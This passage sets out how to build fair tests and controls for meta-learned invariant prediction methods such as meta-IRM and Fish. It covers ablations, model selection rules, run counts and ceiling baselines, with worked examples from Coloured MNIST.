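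A convincing test of a meta-learned invariant predictor needs at least one cue that helps prediction in every training environment, though by different amounts, and whose correlation with the label reverses at test time. It also needs controls that separate the effect of the cross-environment step from that of the rest of the method.

One control would keep the trial update but compute the meta-loss on the environment used for that update. Bae and colleagues ran this for meta-IRM, and Shi and colleagues' random grouping serves the same purpose for Fish. On data such as CivilComments, the control should also keep the balance between groups, which it could do by mixing all 16 groups in each minibatch in the proportions that Fish normally uses. Any remaining advantage for Fish would have to come from separating the groups rather than from giving rare ones more weight.

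Another control would remove the trial update but keep the penalty on unequal losses, which for meta-IRM means setting α to zero. The researchers would have to tune this version again, because the best λ may change when α does. If this version performed as well as the full method, the second derivatives would be unnecessary.

Every method, including ERM, should get the same number of trials and a selection rule that is fixed in advance and uses no test data. Leave-one-out selection requires at least three training environments, so that two remain to compare. Even then, selecting by average accuracy across the omitted environments may pick the wrong model. If a model that relies on colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in the three environments, its average accuracy is 80%, higher than the 75% of a model that relies on shape. Selecting by accuracy in the worst omitted environment would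 favour the shape model, because the colour model's accuracy there is only 70%.

Smaller claimed gains need more runs to support them. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.6 points with three runs each and 0.9 with ten. With that much variation, three runs each could not establish meta-IRM's 1.8-point lead over V-REx on the reversed colours.

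The test environments should cover a range of cue strengths, as in Zhang and colleagues' 19 colour settings, and studies should report both the average and the gap. It would also help to divide each method's error into components, as Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, because a single accuracy does not show why a method failed.

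Finally, the results should be compared with a ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same network trained with the same label noise and tuning, but on data without the shortcut. A model trained on the test environment would be the wrong comparison because on Coloured MNIST it could reach 90% by using the reversed colours. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* describes the same problem in medical data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, greyscale training gives a ceiling of 73.4%, and ERM averages 49.2%. Full-batch IRMv1 closes 74% of the gap between them, and small-batch IRMv1 closes 79%.
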